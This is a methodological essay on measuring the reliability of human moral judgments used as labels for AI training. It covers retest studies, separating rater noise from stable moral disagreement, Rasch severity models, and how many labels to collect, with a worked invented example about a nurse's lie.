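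Even the small drift may not be real. Heise assumed that labels are equally reliable in every session, but people reading six strange stories for the first time may answer more erratically than they do later. The three correlations fit just as well if nobody's view changed and the reliability was 0.60 in the first session and 0.74 in the other two. The formula still gives the correct reliability for the middle session in that case, so the 0.74 is the safest of these figures. A practice round before the first session would make the other figures easier to interpret.

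Rehren ran the same regression on a longer study. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) had asked 127 people three times how far they agreed with general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money. The second session came about two and a half years after the first, and the third a year after that. Answers to the same statement correlated at about 0.71 between the first and second sessions and 0.79 between the second and third, and the slope was −0.32. By the same calculation, reliability was about 0.8 and stability over the three and a half years was about 0.84.

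Opinions on general moral statements changed only moderately over three and a half years. The correlation across the first gap, which was more than two years, was slightly higher than the one-week correlation for the dilemmas. The comparison is loose because the questions and the people differed. But if drift caused most of the inconsistency in moral labels, the correlation should have been much lower across more than two years than across one week.

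### Steady answers and steady rules

*Moral Change or Noise?*, the larger of the two kidney studies, looked for change in the rule behind people's choices as well as in the choices themselves. Vijay Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions, with an average of about 45 hours between one session and the next. On the six repeated choices, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. (As in the smaller study of kidney patients, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a flip rate would be higher.)

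They call this consistency *response stability*. They measured *model stability* by comparing models fitted to a participant's 60 choices in each session, as the smaller study had done, but corrected the agreement for chance the way Cohen's kappa does. A participant can have one kind of stability without the other. Someone who weighs the same considerations every time may still waver on close calls. Someone else may choose the same patients in the six repeated pairs while shifting attention from dependents to waiting time in other pairs.

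Dividing the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | Participants | What changed across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature they cared about most |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Also came to rely on fewer features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
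| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used the most features, and the weights kept shifting |

Keswani and colleagues suggest that the groups change their preferences in different ways. The people who simplified their rule might be getting tired, or they might be working out what they think, and their choices would look the same in both cases. An AI system trained on those choices should ignore the change if they were tired, but rely more on the later choices if they were working out what they think.

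The shifting weights in the last group are weaker evidence of changing views than they seem. The study measured the shift by adding up the squared changes in the weights from each session to the next. This total can never fall, so its strong correlation with session number (0.74) is largely a result of how it was calculated. Noise alone would also make it grow, because a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers gets somewhat different weights each time, even if the person applies the same rule throughout. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that response stability and model stability correlated at 0.65.

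The time between sessions gives better evidence of drift, because noise lowers the agreement between two sessions' models by the same amount whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. Agreement fell as the gap grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12).

Prediction errors show a similar pattern. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session's choices and tested them on later sessions. For the group that was less steady on both measures, errors became significantly more common the further the test session was from the training session in three of the four comparisons. In the regression for models trained on the first session, this group's error rate rises from about 27% after ten choices to 31% after 240. Something besides noise seems to have changed, though it might be fatigue rather than a moral view.

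The differences between groups were larger. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was less steady on both measures than in the group steadier on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group. Part of the gap would remain however good the model was. If a participant departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

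### Is it mere noise?

Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability in people's answers is related to how they deliberate and is not just "random noise". Answers were less stable on choices that a participant's own weights made difficult, among participants who took more features into account, and when participants thought for longer.

This is good evidence against careless clicking, which is unlikely to involve longer thought. It doesn't show that people changed their views, since occasion noise is also larger on close calls.

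The finding about difficulty is also not fully independent of participants' inconsistency. The researchers estimated each participant's weights from the choices that weren't repeated, which avoids the circularity in the smaller kidney study. But inconsistent participants get small weights on everything, because no feature predicts their choices well. The difference between any two patients then looks small, so every choice looks difficult for these participants. Comparing easy and hard choices within each person would avoid this problem.

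Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their study lasted only days, and that preferences may change more over longer periods. Their participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and doctors might decide differently. They also concede that researchers can't tell from choices alone, even over several sessions, why an individual changed, so they recommend asking people for their reasons.

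The reasons people give for their judgments are also limited evidence of a change of mind. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with the steadiest answers were among the least accurate. They tended to name more features than their choices reflected. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong instead propose having some participants read arguments against their earlier judgments between sessions. If those judgments change more than others, and stay changed in a later session, the arguments probably changed people's minds.

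### One view or a spread of views

All of these methods treat a label as a view plus an error. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, suggest instead that a person's values might be a spread of possible judgments, from which each decision is a random draw. On this account, Ana has no single view of the nurse's lie, and her 2 and her 4 are both sincere judgments rather than mistakes.

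Surdina and Sanborn had 80 psychology students answer a questionnaire about moral values six times within about 25 minutes. Students answered with a slider instead of numbered options, which made exact answers hard to remember. The researchers excluded 14 students who failed a check. They reasoned that if a student's repeated answers varied only because of imprecise use of the slider, one source of random variation should explain the differences on all the questions. Their best model had two sources, one affecting answers about harm and fairness and the other affecting answers about loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to stress the first set and conservatives give more weight to the second, so the students may have been slightly more liberal at some moments than at others.

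That is suggestive, but students' answering habits could produce a similar result. The students rated harm and fairness at about 70 on a 100-point scale, and the other three between 42 and 51. A student who began to push the slider further from the middle would have raised her ratings of harm and fairness while barely changing the other three.

Data from three sessions can't distinguish the two accounts, because independent draws from a fixed spread give the same correlations as a fixed view with independent errors, with r13 equal to r12. The accounts differ in what a project should record. Suppose a rater calls an act wrong in seven sessions out of ten. On the usual account, "wrong" is her view and the other three answers are errors. On the sampling account, 70% is the most accurate description of what she thinks, and a majority vote over her own labels would lose some of that information.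 On this account, she has changed her mind only if the 70% changes, and detecting that in one person takes many more than three labels.

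## Deciding whether a stable difference is a moral disagreement

Retests can show that a rater differs stably from others, but an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether the difference reflects a moral view, how she uses the scale, a misunderstanding or a repeated mistake. The analyst first subtracts the general level of her ratings, because without that step he can't say how far she departs from others on a particular case.

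### Shared outrage, scattered dollars

People who agree on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was can still name very different sums in punitive damages, the extra money that American juries award to punish a defendant. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports the experiment that found this, and *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for lawyers.

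The participants, 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county, each read ten stories in which a customer sued a firm over an injury. Some rated how outrageous the firm's conduct was from 0 to 6, others rated how severely to punish it, also from 0 to 6, and the rest named a sum of money. For each of 28 versions of the stories, the researchers then drew simulated juries of 12 at random, took each jury's median answer as its verdict, and repeated the process with new juries. The higher the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, the less the outcome depends on who sits on the jury.

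| Scale | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Dollars have no upper limit, and the participants were given no *modulus*, the psychologists' term for a reference point that sets what a particular sum stands for. Without one, people choose their own. In an example from Sunstein and colleagues, one person gives something a 200 and another gives it a 10. If the first person then gives something else a 500, the second will probably give it about 25. They agree that the new item is two and a half times as great as the old one, and differ only in the unit.

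Taking logarithms turns this kind of disagreement into an ordinary level difference. The two people differ by log 20 on both things (log 200 − log 10 for the first and log 500 − log 25 for the second), so the analyst can subtract the gap like any other rater effect. Zero has no logarithm, so answers of zero need separate treatment, and the median award was zero in several of the stories.

The phrase "shared outrage" can overstate how much individuals agreed. The 0.87 is a correlation between medians of twelve people, in which individual differences largely cancel out. If the correlation between two single ratings is ρ, the correlation between averages of twelve is 12ρ / (1 + 11ρ). If we treat the medians as averages, 0.87 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.36, close to the 0.34 in the invented wrongness study. Individuals could therefore disagree a good deal about particular cases, and Sunstein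 and colleagues acknowledge that they did. Some of that disagreement was occasion noise, but nobody judged the same story twice, so we can't tell how much. All the stories concerned product liability, and the researchers warn that consensus might be weaker on sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

The simplest lesson for a labelling project is to give raters reference points, which it can do by attaching an example act to several points of a wrongness scale. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less once jurors had seen typical awards or examples from similar cases. The example acts must be ones whose ratings nobody disputes, or raters will learn a moral view along with the scale.

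### Estimating each rater's severity

Projects that can't fix the scale in advance can estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it. The usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which the American psychometrician John Linacre published in 1989 for tests that human examiners mark. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 crowdworkers labelled 50,070 social media comments. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it supported genocide. The model is

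log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives answer k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next answer down. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment must be to score highly on this question, α is the rater's severity and τ(k) is the extra step needed to reach answer k. A "severe" rater in this model has a high bar for hatefulness and so calls fewer comments hateful, whereas a rater who is severe about morality calls more acts wrong.

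On a yes-or-no question where θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for a given comment, a rater with α = −1 has log odds of 1.5 and says yes 82% of the time. A rater with α = 1 has log odds of −0.5 and says yes 38% of the time. The model predicts this difference, so it doesn't count against either rater or make the comment's score less certain than it should be. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters don't need to give the same answer, provided each of them interprets the questions consistently. This differs from the approach of projects that use kappa as their main test of quality.

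Most of the raters never saw the same comments. To make their severities comparable, the researchers gave each person 26 comments, including six from a reference set. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that this set contained 70 comments with more than 200 labels each.

Kennedy and colleagues estimated raters' severity with a reliability of 94%, so the estimates distinguish raters very well. But a typical rater finished all 26 comments in 49 minutes, so the severity estimate, α, includes the effect of any mood that lasted through the survey.

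The model also gives each rater a single severity for everything she rates. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic, since a rater can be harsh on some subjects and lenient on others. It also notes that the usual models ignore the order in which she rates them. Suppose a rater judges insults to her own religion harshly and insults to other religions leniently. A single α averages the two, and the moral pattern ends up in the model's errors. Analysts can add a term that lets severity vary with the target of the comment. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine language models that labelled comments from the corpus, and found that the language models differed from human raters in their sensitivity to the targeted group.

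Discarding raters who fit the model badly is riskier than adjusting for severity. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other indicators, to remove raters who seemed to have done poor work. Raters who answer at random fit badly, but so do raters with firm and unusual views. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept, and so as a reason to investigate. A retest is a good way to do this, because a rater with unusual views will depart from the model on the same items again.

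Raters can agree well on a scale whose points don't mean what its designers intended, and the τ thresholds offer another check for this. Each higher answer should require a more hateful comment, so the thresholds should rise in order. When the nine language models answered the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, which most projects would accept, but the thresholds for its five answers were out of order.

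### When adjusting for severity removes a moral view

A Rasch model estimates how severe a rater is but doesn't explain why. In the punitive damages experiment, women rated the conduct 0.52 points more outrageous than men did and wanted punishments 0.37 points more severe, but men and women ranked the cases almost identically. Adjusting for each rater's severity would have removed this difference.

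The women seem to have thought the conduct worse, and the difference was probably more than a habit of choosing high numbers on a short scale. Women were also harsher when different participants answered in dollars. The gap in outrage and punishment was wider when the injured customer was a woman, which a general habit of choosing high numbers can't explain.

A project can test whether a rater's level reflects a moral view by giving all raters the same reference points. If her level then moves most of the way to the average, it mainly reflected how she used the scale. The project can also ask raters what the consequences of an act should be. Someone who rates the nurse's lie 5 but says the hospital should do nothing about it is probably using 5 for small faults, while someone who also wants a formal warning probably considers the lie serious. Ratings on a non-moral question, such as how beautiful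 some pictures are, can reveal a general habit of rating high or low, as in the twin study of beauty. The rater's answers about values may also predict her level, as judges' beliefs about deterrence did in the sentencing survey.

If these checks are inconclusive, the project should keep both the adjusted and the unadjusted labels. The adjusted labels are better for ranking cases, but they can't show how wrong people think a case is, because the adjustment removes some people's sincere strictness.

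### Why two agreement figures are not enough

Once differences in level are set aside, the stable pattern difference remains. To find the causes of disagreement, Abercrombie and colleagues proposed the *reliability-stability matrix*, a two-by-two scheme with these four cells.

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own labels | Varied perspectives, subjective case | Straightforward case |
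| Raters change their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult case, or poor work | Shared errors, or a change in society's values |

The next table gives the results of their two-week retest of 16 crowdworkers on all four tasks. The last column, which is not theirs, divides the raters' disagreement with themselves by their disagreement with each other.

| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Share due to occasion noise |
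|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Less than a quarter of the disagreement was stable, so genuine differences of opinion can't have caused more than that. The stable share was largest when raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, which looks like a matter of logic. The researchers had expected offence and sentiment to be the subjective tasks, where raters would disagree with each other but stick to their own answers.

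To test the matrix, two researchers read the texts and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The matrix implies that raters should be steadier on subjective texts than on ambiguous ones, but agreement didn't differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.26).

The test was too weak for this failure to refute the matrix. The two researchers hardly agreed on which texts were subjective, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 before discussion. The self-agreement figures for single texts were also imprecise. With sixteen retests, each had a standard error of about 11 points, while the standard deviation across texts was 16 points, so chance accounts for nearly half of the variance between texts.

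Even a bigger experiment would leave both lasting misreadings and firm opinions in the top left cell. Telling them apart requires evidence about the rater as well as the text.

### New cases of the same kind

A moral view usually covers more than one case. If Chloe believes that families have a right to the truth, she should also judge a doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient's wife more harshly than other raters do. There is no reason to expect a misreading of one story to recur in another. So the project writes new cases that share the suspected moral feature but little else, and checks whether the rater departs from the average in the same direction.

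In the invented wrongness study, s²cr was 0.9 and s²e was 1.1. If a rater's departures on different cases were unrelated, her average departure over eight new cases, each rated once, would have a standard error of √((0.9 + 1.1) / 8) = 0.5. An average of 1.5 points would be strong evidence of a general view. If she rated the original case eight times instead, the standard error would be smaller, √(1.1 / 8) = 0.37, but her ratings would provide no evidence about other cases.

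An analyst with many raters can add a rater-by-kind term, `(1 | rater:kind)`, to the mixed model. This splits the stable pattern variance into a part that extends across a kind of case and a part confined to single cases. The judges' differing severity towards robbery and fraud in the sentencing survey belongs to the first part.

The analyst should define the categories of case before looking at the labels, or find a pattern in one set of cases and test it in another. Otherwise chance results can look like real patterns. Sixty raters and five categories give 300 average departures, of which about 15 will exceed two standard errors by chance. If a pattern doesn't recur, that doesn't prove the rater made a mistake, because the analyst may have grouped the cases wrongly. For example, a category of "kind lies" would include both deceiving grieving families and flattering a bad cook, and a rater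 may object only to the first.

### Reasons and values

Asking the rater why she chose her label helps to define the right kind of case and gives the project a prediction to test. If Chloe says that the family had a right to know, the project can show her a version in which the family had asked the nurse to spare them the details. Her rating should fall by more than other people's. If a stated reason no longer applies and the label stays the same, the reason probably didn't produce the label. Stated reasons should be checked this way because, in the larger kidney study, even the people with the steadiest answers were often wrong about what had influenced them.

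Questionnaires about values can help show, for many raters at once, whether stable differences in their labels reflect moral disagreement. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of moral judgments about "cancelling" people, raters answered a questionnaire that scores five moral concerns. The researchers found no significant relationship between raters' demographic traits and those scores, so they grouped raters by their answers instead. Age or gender may therefore be a poor substitute for asking about values. But five broad scores won't cover every conviction, and a rater may have a moral reason for her pattern even if the questionnaire doesn't predict it.

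The most careful attempt to use people's reasons for their labels comes from outside morality. In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people explained their labels for 500 pairs of sentences and afterwards judged whether everyone's explanations made sense. Chew and colleagues later analysed this dataset.

The raters upheld 88.6% of their own 1,933 explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no rater upheld their own explanation for it. Removing the labels that their own writers rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, though no rater had overruled another. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error by the raters' own standards. Much disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per pair of sentences.

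A moral project could copy this procedure almost unchanged, but changed labels would be harder to interpret. The raters reviewed their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so another person's good argument could have changed their minds. It is reasonable to call an abandoned label an error in a logic task, but a rater in a moral task may have sincerely held the first view and then the second. A project can reduce this ambiguity by having raters review their own reasons before reading other people's.

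### Clearer facts and wording

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, surveyed research on labelling toxic comments and traced disagreement to four broad sources: differences between raters, problems with the text, unclear instructions and true randomness. They draw a distinction that can be applied by giving raters the missing context, the relevant expertise and enough time. Disagreement from misunderstanding should then shrink, while disagreement from differing beliefs and opinions should stay the same.

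To apply this to a moral case, researchers first ask each rater what they took the facts to be, such as whether the nurse knew that the man had died in pain and whether she could have prevented it. The researchers then add the missing facts to the story and ask for a new label. Some raters should get the original story again as a comparison, because labels can change on retest even when the story doesn't. If the stable variance between raters falls from 1.2 to 0.7 with the added facts and stays at 1.2 without them, about 40% of it came from raters understanding the story differently.

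Raters can differ just as persistently because they interpret the question differently. In the punitive damages experiment, worse injuries led participants to want more punishment but didn't make the firm's conduct seem more outrageous. If one rater takes "how wrong was this?" to mean "how badly did she behave?" and another takes it to mean "how much punishment does she deserve?", they'll differ on every case with a tragic outcome, even if they would answer both questions the same way. Asking the two questions separately shows whether they disagree.

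Clarification must not supply the moral answer, for example by telling raters that the hospital forbids such lies. Some disputed facts can't be looked up, such as whether grieving families are better off not knowing. In those cases, the project can stipulate the fact ("assume that the family will never find out") and see whether the raters still differ. If they don't, they disagreed about consequences rather than values.

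### Shared patterns and lone dissenters

A pattern that many raters share is less likely to be a personal quirk. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds a statistical model on this idea. It assumes that every case has one correct label for each known group of raters, such as women or people over 60, and that the correct labels can differ between groups. In the model, a rater gives her group's label whenever she is trying, and otherwise gives an answer unrelated to the case. The model estimates the groups' labels and each rater's competence, which is the share of the time she is trying.

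In simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels even when the groups often disagreed. Methods that assume one correct label for everyone got more of the minority's labels wrong as disagreement increased. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence also correlated better with the true values, at 0.81 compared with 0.58 for the most similar older model. However, it needs more labels per case when the minority is small. Five labels per case were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 were too few to reach that accuracy when it made up 10%.

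On real data, a classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness in those data didn't vary systematically between demographic groups.

The method's drawback is that it counts sincere disagreement as noise. In a footnote, Ivey and colleagues say they call any deviation from the group's label "spam", whatever its cause. Suppose a rater sincerely disagrees with her group on 20% of yes-or-no cases, equally often in each direction. The model will estimate that she answers carelessly about 40% of the time, because under the model half of her careless answers match the group's label by chance.

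A retest would show that the dissenter isn't careless. A rater who answered at random 40% of the time would match her group with a probability of 0.8 on each occasion, independently, and would change 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of her labels on retest, while the dissenter would change none. NUTMEG doesn't use repeated labels, so it can't make this distinction. The choice of groups matters for the same reason. If the project divides raters by gender when the real division is between religious and secular people, many sincere labels will look careless. Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups based on raters' behaviour could help, but they haven't tested this.

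A pattern isn't a moral view just because many raters share it, since a whole group can misunderstand the same idiom. Counting the people who share a view helps us judge how common it is, but helps much less in judging whether one rater sincerely holds it.

### One shared truth or several?

Chew and colleagues offer a test for a whole dataset instead of a single rater. Their framework has four components: the difficulty of the item, each rater's stable bias, situational noise, and *relational alignment*, where some raters consistently understand or accept one another's labels better than others do. They argue that the raters are probably aiming at one shared truth if disagreement comes mostly from difficult items, but that each person may have her own truth if it depends on the particular raters and pairs of raters.

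They applied the test to the second round of VariErr, in which the four labellers approved or rejected each other's labels and explanations as well as their own. A logistic mixed model split the variation in approval as follows.

| Source | Variance (latent scale) |
|---|---|
| Judge: some people approve more labels than others | 1.16 |
| Item: some pairs of sentences get fewer approvals | 0.94 |
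| Labeller and judge: some judges favour some labellers | 0.23 |
| Labeller: some people's labels get more approvals | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better, but the numbers don't support that conclusion well. By their own formula, the variances for labellers and for pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are much smaller. The largest component is the difference between judges, which may mean only that some people are readier than others to say that an explanation makes sense. That is a level difference, so the doubts about scale use apply to it. Four judges are also far too few to estimate this variance, since the estimate has a standard error of at least 80% of its size.

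The pair component is the most relevant one, and it is small. In four of the 16 pairs, a person judges her own labels, so a tendency to approve one's own work would increase this component. Chew and colleagues list other explanations, such as two raters sharing a shortcut or having learned from the same examples, and describe their result as evidence towards individual truths, not proof.

Their estimate of situational noise has a more basic problem, because nobody labelled the VariErr sentences a second time. According to an appendix to the paper, its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label. The first scores a label as an error if it differs from the consensus. The second gives the same score if the rater later upheld her explanation and the opposite score if she rejected it. So a label that differs from the consensus counts as correct in the second trial if the rater rejected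 her explanation for it. The variance between these trials (a standard deviation of 0.22) reflects the scoring rules and doesn't measure how much a rater's labels vary from day to day.

The idea behind the test is still useful. A moral labeling project could run it with several dozen raters, leave out self-judgments and add a real retest. Groups of raters who accept one another's reasons and reject outsiders' reasons would be much better evidence of moral camps than similar labels alone.

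### A verdict on the nurse's lie

Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dev are among the 60 raters in the invented study. Each rates the nurse's lie in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average wrongness rating is 4 over all cases and 3.5 for the nurse's lie.

| | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the lie | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| General level, compared with other raters | +1.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
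| Label predicted from level and case average | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Departure from the prediction | +0.3 | +1.6 | +2.5 |

With s²e at 1.1, an average of three labels has a standard error of √(1.1 / 3), or about 0.6. Ben's departure is well within that, so his tendency to rate high is enough to explain his labels on this case. The departures of Chloe and Dev are too large to be noise. After two sessions, Chloe's would have been 1.3 with a standard error of 0.7, and the project could not have decided whether it was noise, even though her two labels were identical.

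The project first settles Ben's level by telling every rater that 2 stands for a small fault, such as arriving late for a shift, and 6 for a grave wrong, such as stealing from a patient. Ben now gives the lie a 2 and says the nurse deserves no reprimand, so his earlier 5s came from how he used the scale.

Dev had assumed that the nurse had withheld painkillers and was covering it up. The project adds a sentence to the story saying that the doctors had done everything they could. Dev then gives the lie a 3, and another 3 two weeks later, while raters who see the original story again hardly change their labels on average. In his three earlier ratings, he had been judging a different act from everyone else.

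Chloe understood the story, and the added sentence doesn't change her rating. Her reason is that the family had a right to the truth. On eight new cases in which someone keeps information from people entitled to it, her ratings average 1.2 points above the labels predicted for her, more than twice the standard error of 0.5. On eight harmless lies, such as praising a dull speech, they average only 0.1 points above. When the family in the story has asked not to hear the details, her rating falls from 5 to 3, while the average for other raters falls only from 3.5 to 3.3. A month later, she still stands by her reason.

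Eleven other raters show the same pattern, and most of them give a similar reason, so the view is fairly common. But Chloe's difference from the majority would be a moral disagreement even if no one else shared her view, because she and the majority understand the act and the question in the same way and disagree about what the nurse owed the family.

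## Using the estimates to spend labels and to set targets

The project needed three sessions, a rewritten story and sixteen new cases to find out that Chloe's view of the nurse's lie reflected a moral disagreement. No project can do that for every rater and every case. But a project can use the variance components to help decide where to collect more labels, and to estimate the highest accuracy a model trained on those labels could reach. Both depend on whether the project wants the average view of a population or the view of one person.

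### The average view of a population

Suppose R raters each label a case k times, in separate sittings, and the project averages the labels. If the raters stand for a larger population, the error variance of that average is

s²cr/R + s²e/(Rk)

The stable pattern variance s²cr adds error because the project may have drawn raters who happen to be harsh or lenient about this case, and asking the same people again doesn't reduce that risk. With the components from the invented study of wrongness ratings (s²cr = 0.9 and s²e = 1.1), a project could collect 20 labels on a case in several ways.

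| How to spend 20 labels | Error variance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, once each | 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 raters, twice each | 0.09 + 0.055 = 0.145 | 0.38 |
| 5 raters, four times each | 0.18 + 0.055 = 0.235 | 0.48 |
| 1 rater, 20 times | 0.9 + 0.055 = 0.955 | 0.98 |

Occasion noise contributes 0.055 in every row, so labels from new raters are more useful than repeat labels from the same raters whenever raters have any stable patterns. A project needs repeats to estimate the components, but after that it should collect labels from new raters.

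Estimating how wrong people think an act is, and not only which acts they think are worse, requires adding s²r/R to the error variance. The error variance is then 0.115 for 20 raters and 0.175 for 10 raters asked twice. The same term must be added when different people label different cases, because one case may get stricter raters than another.

Repeat labels from the same raters are as good as labels from new raters only when the raters are a fixed facet, like the three moderators of a small forum. In that case, only s²e/(Rk) counts as error.

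The components also show how many raters to hire. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how well language models draw, needed enough human ratings per drawing for their average to have a reliability of at least 0.75. If ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings, reaching 0.75 takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. For creativity, a pilot with 30 drawings implied seven raters at the best estimate of ρ and twelve at the lower end of its interval, and the researchers chose twelve. For the wrongness ratings, the same rule gives 3 × 2.3 / 1.2, which rounds up to six raters. It gives ten if s²c is 0.75, the bottom of its interval.

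A team must also choose between more cases and more raters per case. With 600 labels, it could label 600 cases once each or 30 cases 20 times each. If the team wants to estimate the average wrongness of all such cases, the error variance (leaving out the raters' levels) is about 0.005 with 600 cases and 0.043 with 30. If it wants to know what people think of each case, the error variance per case is 2.0 with one label and 0.10 with 20.

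This partly explains why published advice conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found, in one dataset of toxic comments, that the best number of ratings per comment depended on how models were scored. The fewest labels needed to detect the worse of two simulated models were 2,500, one per comment, when the score was the match with majority labels, and 1,000, 20 per comment, when it was the match with the whole spread of labels.

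Those budgets account for each rater labelling a batch of 20 comments. A strict rater is strict about her whole batch, so her 20 labels contain less information than 20 labels from different people. When Pandita and colleagues ignored who had labelled what, 500 labels seemed enough for the comparison with majority labels.

### One person's view

Suppose a company wants an assistant to follow Chloe's own moral views. Labels from other people can't average out the noise in hers, so she has to answer again. Over all cases and raters, the reliability of one person's averaged labels is

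(s²c + s²r + s²cr) / (s²c + s²r + s²cr + s²e/k)

In the invented study, this is 0.69 with one label, 0.81 with two and 0.90 with four. For differences between people on a single case, which leave out s²c, the figures are 0.52, 0.69 and 0.81.

Other people's labels are still useful as a starting point. Chloe's general level and the case's average predicted a 3.7 for the nurse's lie, but her three labels averaged 5.3. Some of that gap is probably noise, so the best estimate of her view starts at the prediction and moves a fraction of the way towards her average. With k labels, that fraction is s²cr / (s²cr + s²e/k). It is 0.71 for three labels, which puts her view at about 4.9, and would have been 0.45 for one.

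### How well a model could do

Occasion noise limits how well a model can predict a rater's next label, because the model can't predict her slips and moods. The best prediction is the rater's usual answer if the model's input identifies her, or the most common answer across raters if the model must give one answer per case for everyone.

In the earlier example, half the raters call the nurse's lie wrong 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A model given the rater's identity can be right 90% of the time for the first half and 70% for the second, or 80% overall. A model without it does best by predicting "wrong" for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Stable differences between raters account for the 20-point gap.

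| Labels | Ceiling if the model knows the rater | Ceiling if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's lie, as above | 80% | 60% |
| Invented dataset A (no settled views) | 70% | 70% |
| Invented datasets B and C (fixed views) | 100% | 70% |
| Kidney choice that split 63 to 37 | About 86% | 63% |

A model that scores 70% cannot improve on dataset A, but on B and C it could gain 30 points by using information about who is answering.

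Accuracy doesn't reflect some stable differences between raters. If half the raters said "wrong" 90% of the time and the rest 60%, the accuracy ceiling would be 75% with or without the rater's identity, because "wrong" is the best guess for everyone. Squared error does reflect these differences. If p is a rater's probability of saying "wrong" and P is the average of p across raters, the lowest possible squared error is the average of p(1 − p) for a model given the rater's identity and P(1 − P) for a model without it. The difference is exactly the variance of p between raters. For the graded wrongness ratings, the two limits are 1.1 and 2.3 squared points, or typical errors of about 1.0 and 1.5 points.

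Some researchers use people's retest consistency as the standard for a model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes "digital twins", language models that predict a person's answers from earlier ones. On one dataset they reached 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the human retest benchmark. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the benchmark comes from a fourth survey wave, in which participants repeated 17 tasks from the first three.

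Retest consistency is a useful standard, but it's lower than the true ceiling on a model's accuracy. Someone who gives her usual answer to a two-option question 90% of the time matches her own earlier answer 82% of the time, since either answer may be the unusual one. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, or about 110% of her retest consistency. A model that scores 88% of retest consistency is therefore more than 12% below the ceiling.

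The ceiling also differs from rater to rater. In the larger kidney study, models made more errors for participants whose answers were unstable. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to predict individual raters did worse for raters who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of disagreement added more than 0.02 to the normalised squared error, which would be about 0.7 squared points on a scale from 1 to 7. Without retests, nobody can tell whether those raters hold steady views that a better model could learn or are just noisier, in which case no model could do much better.

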